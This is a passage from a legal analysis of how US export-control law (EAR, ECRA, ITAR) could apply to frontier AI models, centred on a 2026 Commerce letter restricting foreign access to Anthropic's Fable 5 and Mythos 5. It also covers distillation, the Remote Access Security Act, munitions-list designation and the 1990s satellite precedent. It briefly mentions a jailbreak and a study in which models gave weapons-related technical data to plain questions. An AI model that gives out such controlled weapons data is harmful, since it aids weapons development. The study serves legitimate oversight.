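With more notice, Anthropic might be able to check its users' nationality. Banks check the identity of millions of customers, and an AI company could ask for passports. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic soon changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Checks would be harder for business customers, because a company that builds a product on the model would have to check its own staff and possibly its own customers.

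The models became available again before anyone had to try this, so there is no evidence on how many people would provide a passport to use a chatbot, or how many foreign customers would switch permanently to a Chinese or European model. It is also unknown how BIS would have handled a large number of license applications, because it restored access by narrowing the requirement and then withdrawing it.

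Commerce also partly stopped restricting access by nationality. Its second letter approved institutions and gave their foreign employees the same access as everyone else, much as the AI Diffusion Rule had waived its license requirement for the regular employees of American companies. This approach was probably easier to administer and better targeted at the government's concerns. Semafor reports that one concern was that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Checking the nationality of individual users would have done little to address that.

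### The authorities in the letter

The letter cited two legal authorities. One was section 744.22 of the EAR, which allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a license for particular transactions if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with a "military-intelligence end user" or in a "military-intelligence end use". The first Trump administration added these controls in January 2021. According to a letter from senators published by Senator Wyden's office, they cover China and other countries of concern.

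Critics object that the rule concerns spies in a handful of countries, while the order applied to all non-Americans. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the citation odd and adds that the letter never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for imposing a worldwide license requirement on that basis.

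Commerce could answer that diversion usually goes through third countries. A Chinese intelligence officer might open an account through a front company in Singapore, and a license requirement for China alone would not cover that account. This is a fair argument for covering Singapore but a much weaker one for covering a dentist in Toronto or Anthropic's own researchers. The same reasoning would justify requiring a worldwide license for anything a spy might find useful.

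The other authority was a section of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It fits the breadth of the order better because it is not tied to particular countries, but it presents a procedural difficulty. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 about the next paragraph of the statute, which they read as requiring an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology as emerging. They asked whether the department had followed that process and, if not, what allowed it to skip it (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

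Commerce seems to have wanted the speed of the military intelligence rule and the breadth of the statute. It could have had both in a more orderly way. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category for items that do not yet have a permanent entry on the control list. The control would set technical thresholds, so every developer with a model above them would know that it was covered.

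### Weights, outputs and access

Even if Commerce may control a model, it still has to identify an export. The export could be the weights, the model's answers, or the use of the model over the internet.

The weights are the easiest case. The Harvard essay concludes that giving a person access to them is probably a release of technology, and BIS had classified them as technology in 4E091, which was still in the regulations that June, though unenforced. But a control on weights would have missed nearly everyone Commerce wanted to stop, because Fable 5's users never received the weights. Rozenshtein points out that it would instead affect Anthropic's own employees on temporary visas, including some of the researchers best placed to fix a jailbreak.

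The model's outputs are more promising in one way, because the user plainly receives them. Rozenshtein argues that some outputs could meet the EAR's definition of technology. If Fable 5 gave a user in Brazil detailed instructions for building hacking software that has its own entry on the Commerce Control List, those instructions could be controlled technology, even though a machine wrote them. If the same user asked for help with a cover letter, the answer would not be controlled technology.

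A theory based on outputs supports a rule against certain answers, or a requirement to filter them out. To justify a ban on all foreign use under that theory, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted, which was the point in dispute. The letter did not make that argument. It required a license for the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. The Harvard essay adds that most of the outputs in question did not exist yet, and BIS has taken the position that potential access to technology is not a release.

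That leaves hosted access, which is what the order cut off. A release has to reveal controlled information. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is theoretical or potential access. A customer who asks Fable 5 to fix a spreadsheet sees the fixed spreadsheet but not the model's weights, architecture or source code, and could not work out any parameter from the reply.

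For customers abroad, Commerce could skip the idea of release and argue that Anthropic had sent the model out of the country. But BIS's own 2014 advisory opinion on a "cloud-based storefront" concluded that software is not exported when customers use an application online without downloading it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits this opinion with allowing online software to grow quickly, because providers did not have to treat every customer interaction as a possible export. The firm also warns that BIS's opinions on cloud computing are specific to their facts and were never meant as a complete set of rules. Commerce could try to distinguish a model that writes working attack code from the business software of 2014, but it would need to explain why someone using the model online receives the software when someone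 using business software online does not.

The Harvard essay also suggests that a model in such wide use might count as published software, which the EAR exclude. This argument for Anthropic seems weaker, because Anthropic gave the public access to the model without releasing the software. If using Fable 5 does not count as receiving it, then Anthropic has not published it either.

The government does restrict cloud services under other laws. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia, for example, cover some of these services under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president power over many kinds of transactions with foreigners, not only exports. According to the Harvard essay, this statute probably wouldn't have worked much better for Anthropic's models, partly because it bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.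 The ITAR's controls on helping foreigners use a defense article may be more useful to the government.

The general difficulty, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that the weights stay in the United States while access to a capability crosses the border. Export law was developed for things that move, and it is unclear how far it can be stretched to cover a model that stays in place and answers questions from users abroad.

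### The distillation argument

Commerce's best reply is that using a model can amount to copying it. In distillation, someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The second model can gain much of the first one's ability, although its owner never sees the original weights. Anthropic cannot easily deny this, because it has often complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories distill its models.

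Suppose a Chinese laboratory opens thousands of accounts, collects millions of a model's answers about finding software flaws, and trains its own model on them. If export controls are meant to keep a capability from certain parties, they have failed here just as they would have if someone had stolen part of the original model's weights.

The Harvard essay makes two objections. First, most users never distill anything, so Commerce can show only potential access, which BIS has said is not a release. Second, giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If the chance of extraction does not matter there, it is hard to see why it should matter for a chatbot.

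The analogy fits users inside the United States well but users abroad less well, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. It also depends on distillation being about as hard as reverse engineering, which may not be true if foreign laboratories are already distilling models on a large scale.

A more basic problem is that distillation takes an enormous number of questions, so the argument could justify limits on bulk use, checks on large accounts, or a license requirement for foreign AI companies, but not cutting off a lawyer in Canada who asks ten questions a day. The argument also has little to do with the jailbreak that prompted the letter, because a laboratory could distill a model's ordinary coding ability without getting past any safeguards.

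Other parts of the government have not treated distillation as an export. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS dealt with a similar problem by controlling the weights of some models trained on a closed model's answers, but it did not control the questions and answers. In October 2026 a bipartisan group of lawmakers proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on countering distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Their proposal suggests they did not think every query from abroad already needed a license.

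### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case management software for lawyers. Its product depended on Fable 5, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23 it sued the government in federal court in Washington, DC, asking the judge to set the order aside. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and that Fable 5 and its outputs were informational materials.

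Legion dropped the case before the judge decided it, after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court has therefore ruled on whether hosted access to a model is an export.

It may be some time before a court tests Commerce's reading of the law. The developer has the strongest claim but also the most to lose by suing, since it needs the government's goodwill for its next model. HSF Kramer advises companies in Anthropic's position to consider whether negotiating would get a faster and better result than suing. That is probably good advice, but if every company negotiates, Commerce can keep using its reading without having to defend it in court.

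The departments of State, Defense and Energy review export license applications, but Kessler testified that an is-informed letter does not require their formal approval and that no interagency review of the Anthropic letter had taken place. Adding an item to the munitions list would be slower in this respect, because State needs Defense's agreement.

At the same hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next company come forward for the government's voluntary pre-release review. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the agency increasingly made policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler did not think more regulation necessarily meant more national security.

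### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the letter, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would add "remote access" to the activities that ECRA covers, alongside exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. The letter was written as though Commerce already had the power this bill would give it. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

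Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown treat the bill as a sign that current law does not cover hosted access. The bill is decent evidence of that, but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes a law to settle a doubt about existing law. Gabe Amo, speaking for the Democrats, claimed only that the law does not "explicitly" cover remote access. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator McCormick's office, uses the same word about ECRA.

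The House text defines remote access as a foreign person's access, over a network, to an item under US jurisdiction that is in a different place from that person. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition lists no countries, although a cosponsor of the bill told the House that it was limited to people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The definition would apparently cover a French citizen using a model on a server in Virginia, whether from Paris or from a hotel in Chicago.

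Most of the debate was about Chinese companies renting advanced chips, and the Senate's version of the bill is narrower. Latham & Watkins describes it as referring to access for purposes such as training AI models that could help someone acquire weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a think tank that supports the bill, argues that this version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly even for chips. It is even less clear that the Senate's version would cover a customer who rents no computing power and only sends questions to a finished model.

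The House passed its version of the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, and the Senate's version went to the Banking Committee. The bill had not become law by June 25, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. If this one also stalls until this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

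If the bill became law, BIS would still have to write rules specifying which items and users need a license. The House version would let BIS regulate foreign use of a hosted model without having to argue that a chat is a release or that an answer is an export. But the bill amends only ECRA, the statute behind Commerce's controls, so the State Department would still have to base any authority over hosted models on the Arms Export Control Act.

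## Whether frontier weights could be designated a defense article

The Arms Export Control Act would give the government ample authority to designate the weights themselves, whatever it implies for hosted access. Section 38 lets the President "designate those items which shall be considered as defense articles and defense services", and the items he designates make up the US Munitions List. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* requires him to use this power to further world peace and the country's security and foreign policy, which rules out very little. An item does not have to be a weapon or have been designed for military use.

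The President has delegated the power to designate defense articles to the State Department, which needs the Defense Department's agreement. If both departments wanted frontier weights on the US Munitions List, they could almost certainly put them there. It is much less likely that a general-purpose model is already covered by an entry that State wrote for something else.

### Challenging or reversing a designation

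A developer would have trouble challenging a designation in court because section 38(h) bars judicial review of the designation of items as defense articles "in regulations issued under this section." If State added AI weights to the Munitions List, a company that sued, arguing that a chatbot is not a munition in the ordinary sense, would probably lose before a judge considered that argument.

Section 38(h)'s bar on judicial review covers designations in regulations, so a company might still be able to dispute whether its own model fits the description in an entry. If State listed models above a certain level of hacking ability, the bar would protect its choice of level, but less clearly its conclusion that a particular model had reached that level. But State's regulations, as reproduced in the eCFR, describe decisions under the act more broadly as highly discretionary and therefore excluded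 from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make rules and how people can challenge them. A judge might give this limited weight, since State wrote the regulation.

A developer could also bring constitutional claims, and courts are generally reluctant to read a statute as barring them unless Congress was explicit. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, argue that the Constitution significantly constrains two related policies, licensing AI models and classifying AI research. They think the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs. It is less clear that the amendment would protect the weights, which people do not write or read.

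Section 38(f) requires the President to notify the foreign affairs committees of both houses at least 30 days before removing an item from the list, but not before adding one. The notice must describe any controls that other laws will impose on the item after its removal.

If the government had put Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the munitions list on June 12, 2026, instead of sending Anthropic a letter, it could not have taken them off 18 days later. The earliest possible removal date would have been July 12, and only if the government had notified Congress of the removal on the day it listed them. State could have issued licenses in the meantime, but the models would have remained munitions.

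### State's criteria

State's own criteria are narrower than the statute. Under eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*, State may designate an article that fits an existing entry on the Munitions List or performs as well as something on the list. It also "shall" treat an article as a defense article in future if the article provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage such that it warrants control". This last test is a bit circular, and the policy does not define "critical", so officials have a lot of discretion in applying it.

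Under a note to the same policy, a buyer's intended use of an article, military or civilian, is not by itself a factor in whether it belongs on the list. A developer could not keep its model off the list simply by showing that its foreign customers use it for civilian work such as writing marketing copy.

The cost to industry also has little formal place in the analysis. When the State Department revised the list in January 2025, it said that the costs and benefits of a change depend on the item's effect or usefulness, not on its economic value or how widely it is sold. It added that it had no useful estimates of how often companies would apply to export the newly listed items. AI companies would complain about lost sales, and officials would presumably listen, but State would not have to calculate the losses before acting.

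### The underwater drone precedent

State revised the munitions list in 2025 through an interim rule in January and a final rule in August. The additions included new nerve agents, exoskeletons under development for the Defense Department and the F-47 fighter. State did not announce an entry for AI models in either rule, and the eCFR's version of the list for July 9, 2026, has no category for them.

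The US Munitions List includes large underwater drones, which are the best recent precedent for listing a technology for its capabilities even though it has real civilian uses. The entry covers uncrewed, untethered vessels that have a gross weight rating above 3,000 pounds and are designed to operate without human interaction for more than 24 hours or 70 nautical miles.

Three commenters told the State Department that this entry would cover vessels in civilian use, including some models of Kongsberg Discovery's HUGIN, which oceanographers and the oil and gas industry use. State reviewed the vessels and accepted that some had civilian uses, but kept the entry because it wanted to control large vessels that a buyer could easily turn into a weapon, a weapons carrier or a spying platform. It estimated that 3,000 pounds was the minimum size that would allow significant weaponization, given how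 it expected the technology to develop. The 24-hour limit reflects how long the information behind a military or intelligence mission typically stays useful.

So an article can qualify even if nobody designed it for military use. A model that is very good at finding flaws in its owner's software is also good at finding them in other people's, and a buyer would need to do even less to convert it than to convert a research submarine. The weight limit is a rough stand-in for dangerous capability, much as 10^26 training operations was in Commerce's 4E091.

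State softened the entry with a new license exemption for vessels up to 8,000 pounds. A company can temporarily take one abroad, and maintain and operate it there, for certain civilian work, provided that no foreign person gets ownership, control or registration of it. State added the exemption partly because it learned that some American companies sell services that use these vessels rather than the vessels themselves. Developers of closed AI models similarly sell a model's answers and keep its weights. State could write a comparable exemption for hosted access, though it would be harder to police because users decide what to ask a chatbot, whereas a company running an underwater survey controls where its drone goes.

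However, State removed some anti-jam antennas from the list in the same revision, partly because of their civilian use. It noted that commercial use was increasing, that no multilateral regime controlled the antennas, and that other countries producing them did not treat them as munitions. An AI developer could probably make similar points about its weights. The difference seems to be that State no longer thought the antennas gave a critical military advantage, so the developer would also have to persuade State that its weights don't give one.

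### Four routes onto the list

| Route | Who decides | Speed | Public notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New entry by regulation | State, with Defense's agreement | Could be immediate; the 2025 revision took effect 240 days after publication | Federal Register publication; comments optional |
| Category XXI | The director of State's Office of Defense Trade Controls Policy | No set timetable; could be very fast | No comment period; duty to publish each decision unclear |
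| Commodity jurisdiction ruling | DDTC, after consulting Defense and Commerce | Preliminary response within 10 working days; no firm final deadline | No comment period; requests are confidential |
| Act of Congress | Congress and the President | Usually months or years | Public bill and votes |

A new entry is the most orderly route. State did not have to consult anyone outside government on the 2025 revision, but it published the interim rule in January, took comments until March 18 and delayed the changes until September 15. Some of the August changes, such as the removal of lead-free birdshot, had no comment period.

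State can also keep a temporary change in place for a long time. In December 2023 it temporarily modified the aircraft category so that parts used in the KF-21, a South Korean fighter, would stay on the list. It extended the modification in November 2024, and the 2025 revision replaced it.

Category XXI, the last on the list, is a holding category. State can put any unlisted article there until it amends the category where the article belongs, and it has no deadline for doing so. Category XXI resembles Commerce's holding category, 0Y521, but articles in it are controlled as munitions. The director of the policy office decides whether to include an article, whether to control related items through a catch-all, and whether to make the article ineligible for particular license exemptions. One official could therefore decide both that a model is a munition and how strictly to control it. Defense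 presumably must still agree, as the general rule requires, although the note on Category XXI names only the director.

When DDTC considers a product for Category XXI, it looks at what the product does, how well it does it, and how other countries control such items. It does not consider the history of the product's design, development and use, as it would for an ordinary entry, so Category XXI is the natural place for a general model with a dangerous ability that nobody intended. The comparison with other countries would probably favor the developer, because it is unsettled how existing control lists apply to trained models, as SIPRI's *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models* describes.

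Category XXI is also more open to legal challenge than a new entry. Under State's rules, as reproduced on the legislation site Lexaris, only amendments made under section 38 change the scope of the munitions list. If the director wrote to tell a developer that its model was now in Category XXI, State would argue that the category is itself a regulation and covers whatever the director puts in it. The developer would reply that a letter to one company is not a regulation, so section 38(h) does not protect the decision. The developer's argument seems fairly good, but a ruling might take a year or more, and the controls would stay in force until then.

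A commodity jurisdiction ruling applies to one product. According to eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction*, a company can also use the procedure to ask the State Department to reconsider an item already on the Munitions List. The company can appeal the decision only within the department, first to the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Defense Trade Controls, who has 30 days to decide, and then to the Assistant Secretary for Political-Military Affairs.

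A developer might request a ruling to protect itself. If DDTC decides that a model belongs under Commerce's jurisdiction, the developer has written confirmation that the model is not a defense article. An entry on Commerce's own list does not give the same protection, so 4E091 would not have stopped State from listing the weights. Still, most developers will probably prefer not to ask, because State can override a ruling by amending the Munitions List or issuing a later ruling. A developer that releases a new model every few months would also have to keep asking, and each request would invite the government to look for reasons to control the model.

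Congress could pass a law designating frontier weights without following State's criteria, much as it moved commercial satellites to the munitions list by law in 1999. State could not reverse that decision on its own. There is little sign so far that Congress is interested. It amended section 38 in 2025, but the changes CustomsMobile lists for that year concern only the special exemption for trade with Australia and the United Kingdom.

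### The "specially designed" test

Many entries on the list cover only items that are "specially designed" for some purpose, which excludes most general-purpose software. eCFR's *Specially designed* sets out the two-stage test.

Software is caught at the first stage if its development gave it properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for the performance described in the entry, or if it is for use in or with a defense article. The second stage releases some of what the first stage catches. Two of the releases matter for AI:

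- The developer made the software knowing that it was for use with both items on the munitions list and items off it.
- The developer made it as general-purpose software, with no particular product or type of product in mind.

The developer needs documents from the time of development to prove either one, such as design papers, marketing plans or contracts. State counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, and it can infer that awareness from a developer's willful avoidance of the facts.

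A frontier developer should be able to meet this standard easily, because it will have thousands of pages about selling the model to programmers, accountants and schools. Signing a military contract before training would not necessarily disqualify the developer, because the first release allows for mixed use.

The releases apply only to entries that use the words "specially designed". Some entries describe an item by its function alone. Category XVI, for example, covers tools that model or simulate the environments created by nuclear detonations, regardless of why they were made. A general model that could write such a simulation on request is probably not itself a simulation tool, but its developer would have to establish this from the meaning of "tool", not from its marketing plans.

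### A model fine-tuned for weapons targeting

If a defense contractor trains a general model further on sensor data so that it can identify vehicles, rank them as targets and pass coordinates to a missile battery, the new weights are very likely already a defense article.

Several entries could apply. Category XII covers fire control systems by function, and Category XI covers command and control systems specially designed to integrate or employ certain other defense articles. If the weights are not a system in their own right, they are probably software directly related to one, which makes them technical data. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* (2026) similarly argues that State is unlikely to regard AI for target identification or weapons guidance as commercially separable from the weapon, and that the case for control gets stronger the more deeply the AI is built into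 the weapon. The firm adds that a training dataset could be technical data if it reflects the performance of listed weapons.

This does not make the original model a munition, because its developer made it for general use and the contractor did the military work. The boundary looks odd because the contractor's version contains nearly everything in the original, but the law draws the same kind of line when someone installs a commercial computer in a tank.

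The line between controlled and uncontrolled files is less clear if the contractor stores its changes separately. Developers can fine-tune a model by training a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter, without changing the original weights. The adapter might then be the only controlled file until someone combines it with the model, at which point the see-through rule would apply to the combined version.

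Military funding can also affect whether an item is a defense article. Category XI covers developmental electronic equipment and systems funded by the Defense Department, unless the contract identifies them as being for both civil and military applications. Weights are probably not an electronic system, but a developer taking Pentagon money to train a general model would be wise to have the contract identify the model as being for both.

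### A general model that is good at hacking

Claude Mythos 5 is a realistic example here. Two existing entries come close to covering such a model.

Category XI(b) covers software specially designed for intelligence purposes that collects, monitors or exploits the electromagnetic spectrum, or produces information from it. The entry applies regardless of the transmission medium, so State could argue that it covers signals in a cable, and therefore breaking into networks. It also covers software for counteracting such activities, which might include some defensive tools. But the entry is limited to "specially designed" software. Under the general-purpose release, there is a good case for exempting a model that can hack because it learned to program, but not for exempting a version trained for an intelligence agency to break into foreign networks.

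Category XIII(b)(3) covers "military or intelligence cryptanalytic systems", including software. Cryptanalysis means breaking ciphers, and most software flaws don't involve ciphers, so the entry is a poor fit for hacking in general. It would better fit a model that could break a widely used cipher. The entry does not use "specially designed", which leaves the meaning of "military or intelligence" uncertain. The phrase more likely describes the kind of system, which would exclude an ordinary commercial model. If it described the user instead, the same model would become a munition when an intelligence agency subscribed to it.

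State would therefore probably need Category XXI or a new entry. Performance equivalent to a listed item is one ground for designation, so State could also argue that the model performs as well as hacking software already on the list. But it would have to identify that software, and the best examples are presumably secret.

The main dispute would be over whether the model gives a critical advantage. Anthropic's own descriptions of Mythos 5 would help State's case a great deal. But the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests of the June jailbreak, which weakens the case for a critical advantage. Those tests, however, are weak evidence about what the strongest models can do against well-defended targets. State would need to compare the model with the best foreign ones on such targets, and repeat the tests fairly often.

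### A general model that can explain missile design

A capable model may give a useful answer when asked how to keep a missile stable in flight. The missile category does not cover the model's weights, because the model is neither a missile nor specially designed for one. It might cover the answer as technical data, because the ITAR's definition of that term does not depend on whether a person or a machine produced the information.

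*AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published in Just Security, describes the Law Reform Institute's test of whether AI models produce technical data covered by the munitions list. The institute's researchers worked with an expert who used to analyze commodity jurisdiction requests for DDTC, and questioned publicly available models from four leading US developers on several categories of the list. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category.

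The researchers used plain questions and no jailbreaks, so a determined user might have obtained more. They do not name the categories because they did not want to publish a guide to evading the ITAR. This is reasonable, but outsiders therefore cannot check the result or tell whether the answers concerned rifle barrels or reentry vehicles. Nobody built the items to test whether the answers were correct. The researchers call the test a proof of concept, and it is decent evidence that models can produce material that looks like technical data to an expert. It does not establish how much the material would help someone build a weapon.

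The other uncertainty is how much of it was public already. Information in the public domain is not technical data, and models learn largely from public text. The researchers give three reasons why the exclusion might not apply:

1. A model can combine scattered facts into something that no one has published.
2. Material from a website may not meet the ITAR's narrow definition of "public domain".
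3. An answer to one user is not a publication.

The argument about combining facts is the most important. If a model uses ten textbook facts to work out a guidance design that appears in none of the textbooks, the design could be new technical data even though every fact was public. The argument about websites is correct under the regulations but has the strange result that a chatbot could violate the ITAR by repeating a web page the user could open directly. State would be unwise to bring that case. The point about individual answers matters only for new information, since a public fact stays public when someone repeats it privately.

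The article does not explain how the expert told new information from repeated information, and the finding's significance depends heavily on this. The exclusion would remove most of the problem if most of the answers restated library books, but the problem would grow with each generation of models if the models were doing original engineering.

The researchers argue that if a closed model gives a controlled answer to a user abroad, the exporter is the company that developed and runs the model, because it decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. The user is only the recipient. Civil liability under these rules is strict, so the company might be liable even if a user tricked the model. The company cannot reliably classify each answer as it is generated, because classification can take an expert hours and depends on the user's nationality. It also cannot block every topic on the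 two control lists without making the model much less useful for ordinary engineering. The researchers want the agencies to concentrate on the most sensitive technologies and stop expecting zero failures, which seems sensible. When they wrote, neither DDTC nor BIS had issued authoritative guidance.

The breadth of "technical data" also affects people who test models for dangerous knowledge, because they have to elicit the information to find out whether the model has it. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the ITAR create difficulties for this work, even for informal discussions with foreign nationals about how a model could help weaponize anthrax.

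### Why controlled answers do not make the weights a munition

Some model weights could already be on the munitions list because they contain technical data. If a developer trained a model on controlled missile drawings and the model could reproduce them exactly, State could reasonably treat the weights as a copy of the drawings in an unusual file format. But a model's ability to produce technical data does not always mean that its weights contain that data.

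A model that works out a similar design from physics textbooks is more like an engineer. The ITAR restrict what an engineer may tell foreigners about missiles, but they do not make the engineer a defense article. The definition of technical data covers information, not the ability to generate it.

The broader reading would also have implausible consequences, and State has not acted as though it accepts them. All the models in the Law Reform Institute's test would have been munitions on the day their developers finished training them, and so would any open model of similar ability that people around the world have already downloaded. Every developer with foreign staff would have been exporting munitions in its own offices.

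Still, the test matters for designation. Evidence that a model gives good, original advice on weapons would help State argue that the weights provide a critical military advantage. It also suggests that State could act against particular answers without designating anything, since technical data about listed weapons is already controlled. This would be much narrower than listing the weights and would leave foreign customers free to use the model for everything else, but it would not address a foreign buyer who obtained the weights and removed the filters.

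### Writing an entry for model weights

If State listed weights, it would have to specify which ones. It generally prefers to describe an item's form, function and performance. It could instead name specific models, as it names the F-47 and other aircraft, but it warned in its 2025 rules that lists of individual items or model numbers become incomplete when someone renames or slightly modifies a product. AI developers often rename and slightly modify their models.

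A performance entry might cover any model that can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended software without human help. This comes closest to what would worry State. But a model's measured performance can improve after its release, because users find better ways to prompt it, connect it to new tools or fine-tune it. An underwater drone's weight, by contrast, does not change as customers learn to use it better. A developer could lawfully send its weights to a partner in Japan in March and discover in June that they had already met the definition of a munition when it sent them.

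A threshold based on training computation, like the one in 4E091, would avoid this problem because the developer knows the figure before it exports anything. But it would cover every large model, including any with no notable military ability, and miss a small model that was unusually good at hacking. Commerce could accept this imprecision more easily, since it controls many items with ordinary civilian uses. State would have to be prepared to argue that every model above the threshold gives a critical military or intelligence advantage.

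## Satellites: moved to the munitions list in 1999 and partly back in 2014

In 1998 Congress ordered the State Department to treat all commercial satellites as munitions, including those that relayed television channels. Most of them stayed on the US Munitions List for more than 15 years.

### American satellites on Chinese rockets

The State Department originally controlled all satellite exports. In 1992 the first Bush administration gave Commerce control of communications satellites that had none of nine kinds of sensitive features. According to the Congressional Research Service's history of the episode, *China*, Secretary of State Warren Christopher decided in October 1995 to keep the rest under State, but President Clinton overruled him in March 1996. Commerce took over that November.

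By then American companies were regularly launching satellites from China. The Reagan administration had first allowed this in 1988, and a 1995 agreement let China charge up to 15% less than Western launch companies. But satellite rockets have a good deal in common with missiles. China's CSS-4 intercontinental missile also served as the booster for several of its Long March rockets, so helping China work out why a Long March had exploded might also help it with the missile.

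This happened three times. In December 1992, a Long March rocket exploded while carrying Optus B2, an Australian satellite made by Hughes Electronics. Hughes and China's launch company investigated for seven months, and each denied blame. But a House committee later found that Hughes had recommended improvements to the rocket's nose cone in 1993.

On January 26, 1995, a Long March rocket carrying Apstar 2, another Hughes satellite, exploded. Hughes investigated for about six months and wrote a report for the insurers. A licensing officer at Commerce cleared the report for release to the Chinese without consulting State or Defense. When the Defense Department saw the documents in 1998, it concluded that Hughes had shown Chinese engineers how to improve their analysis of the forces on a rocket in flight and had revealed serious flaws in how they modeled the nose cone.

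On February 15, 1996, another Long March rocket exploded, destroying the Intelsat 708 satellite and hitting a village. China reported six deaths, which is probably too low. It blamed a faulty solder joint in the guidance system, but insurance companies wanted confirmation from outside China. Loral, the satellite's manufacturer, led a review committee that included Hughes and met with Chinese engineers once in Palo Alto and once in Beijing. On May 7, the committee's draft report went to all participants, including the Chinese. Three days later, Loral's export control executive told the chairman not to send it to China. Loral then reported itself to State and Defense.

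### The Cox committee and the penalties

In April 1998 the *New York Times* reported that the Justice Department was investigating both companies. The House set up a select committee under Representative Christopher Cox, which unanimously concluded that Hughes and Loral had broken the law and made China's rockets more reliable, and that the information would also be useful for future missiles. The committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC* quotes a government team that was most concerned that Chinese engineers had seen Western methods of diagnosing failures. This concern is reasonable because engineers can use a good diagnostic method on every rocket they build, not just the one with a faulty solder joint.

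It is less clear how much China gained. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence of American technology in the missiles China had already deployed, and thought that help from other countries probably mattered more. It still concluded that the information would let China improve its present and future missiles. After 1996 China reported 28 successful launches in a row, which could be due to what it learned from the Americans or to its own improvements in manufacturing, such as better soldering.

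Loral settled with State in 2002 for $20 million, including a $14 million fine, without admitting or denying the charges. State charged Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, with 123 violations. They settled in 2003 for $32 million. Both totals included money the companies spent on their own compliance programs. The Justice Department ended its criminal investigations of Loral and Hughes without bringing charges.

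State brought these cases under the ITAR. Helping a foreign launch company investigate a failure was already a defense service, even if Commerce had licensed the satellite. Congress therefore did not need to move satellites to the munitions list to outlaw what the companies did.

A better argument for the transfer was that splitting satellite licensing between Commerce and State had left gaps. Defense did not monitor three Chinese launches of Hughes satellites in 1995 and 1996, because it monitored only launches that needed a State license, and these didn't. But the government had required monitors for Commerce-licensed satellites since late 1996, so by 1998 it had already closed that gap, at least in its rules.

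### Eleven months from news story to munition

The House included a transfer in its version of the annual defense bill in May 1998, and House and Senate negotiators agreed to it in September. Clinton said he "strongly opposed" the transfer but signed the bill on October 17. The transfer took effect on March 15, 1999, about eleven months after the first newspaper story. The Department of State (1999) published its rule putting the satellites on the munitions list a week later.

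Congress ordered the transfer on the basis of press reports, hearings and leaks from classified studies. Congress's own Cox committee did not approve its report until December 30, 1998, ten weeks after the law was enacted. But some accounts credit the report with the transfer, including the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), a study of the space industry.

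*Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522* moved "all satellites and related items" on Commerce's list to the munitions list, and defined related items to include fuel, test equipment and replacement parts. It set no performance threshold and made no exception for satellites that customers could buy just as easily in another country, such as France. Companies could keep the Commerce licenses they already had or had applied for. The law also removed the president's authority to move satellites back to Commerce.

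### What changed for the companies

The first change was in how long a license took. Commerce had 90 days to act on an application and weighed trade as well as security, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*. State had no deadline and assigned fewer people to its reviews.

Congress added special controls for launches in countries that were not NATO members or other major allies. The Defense Department had to monitor every aspect of such a launch, including technical discussions, at the satellite company's expense. The company also had to tell Defense in advance about every meeting with the launch provider. If the launch failed, the company needed a license from State before it could join the investigation. This last requirement addressed what Hughes and Loral had done.

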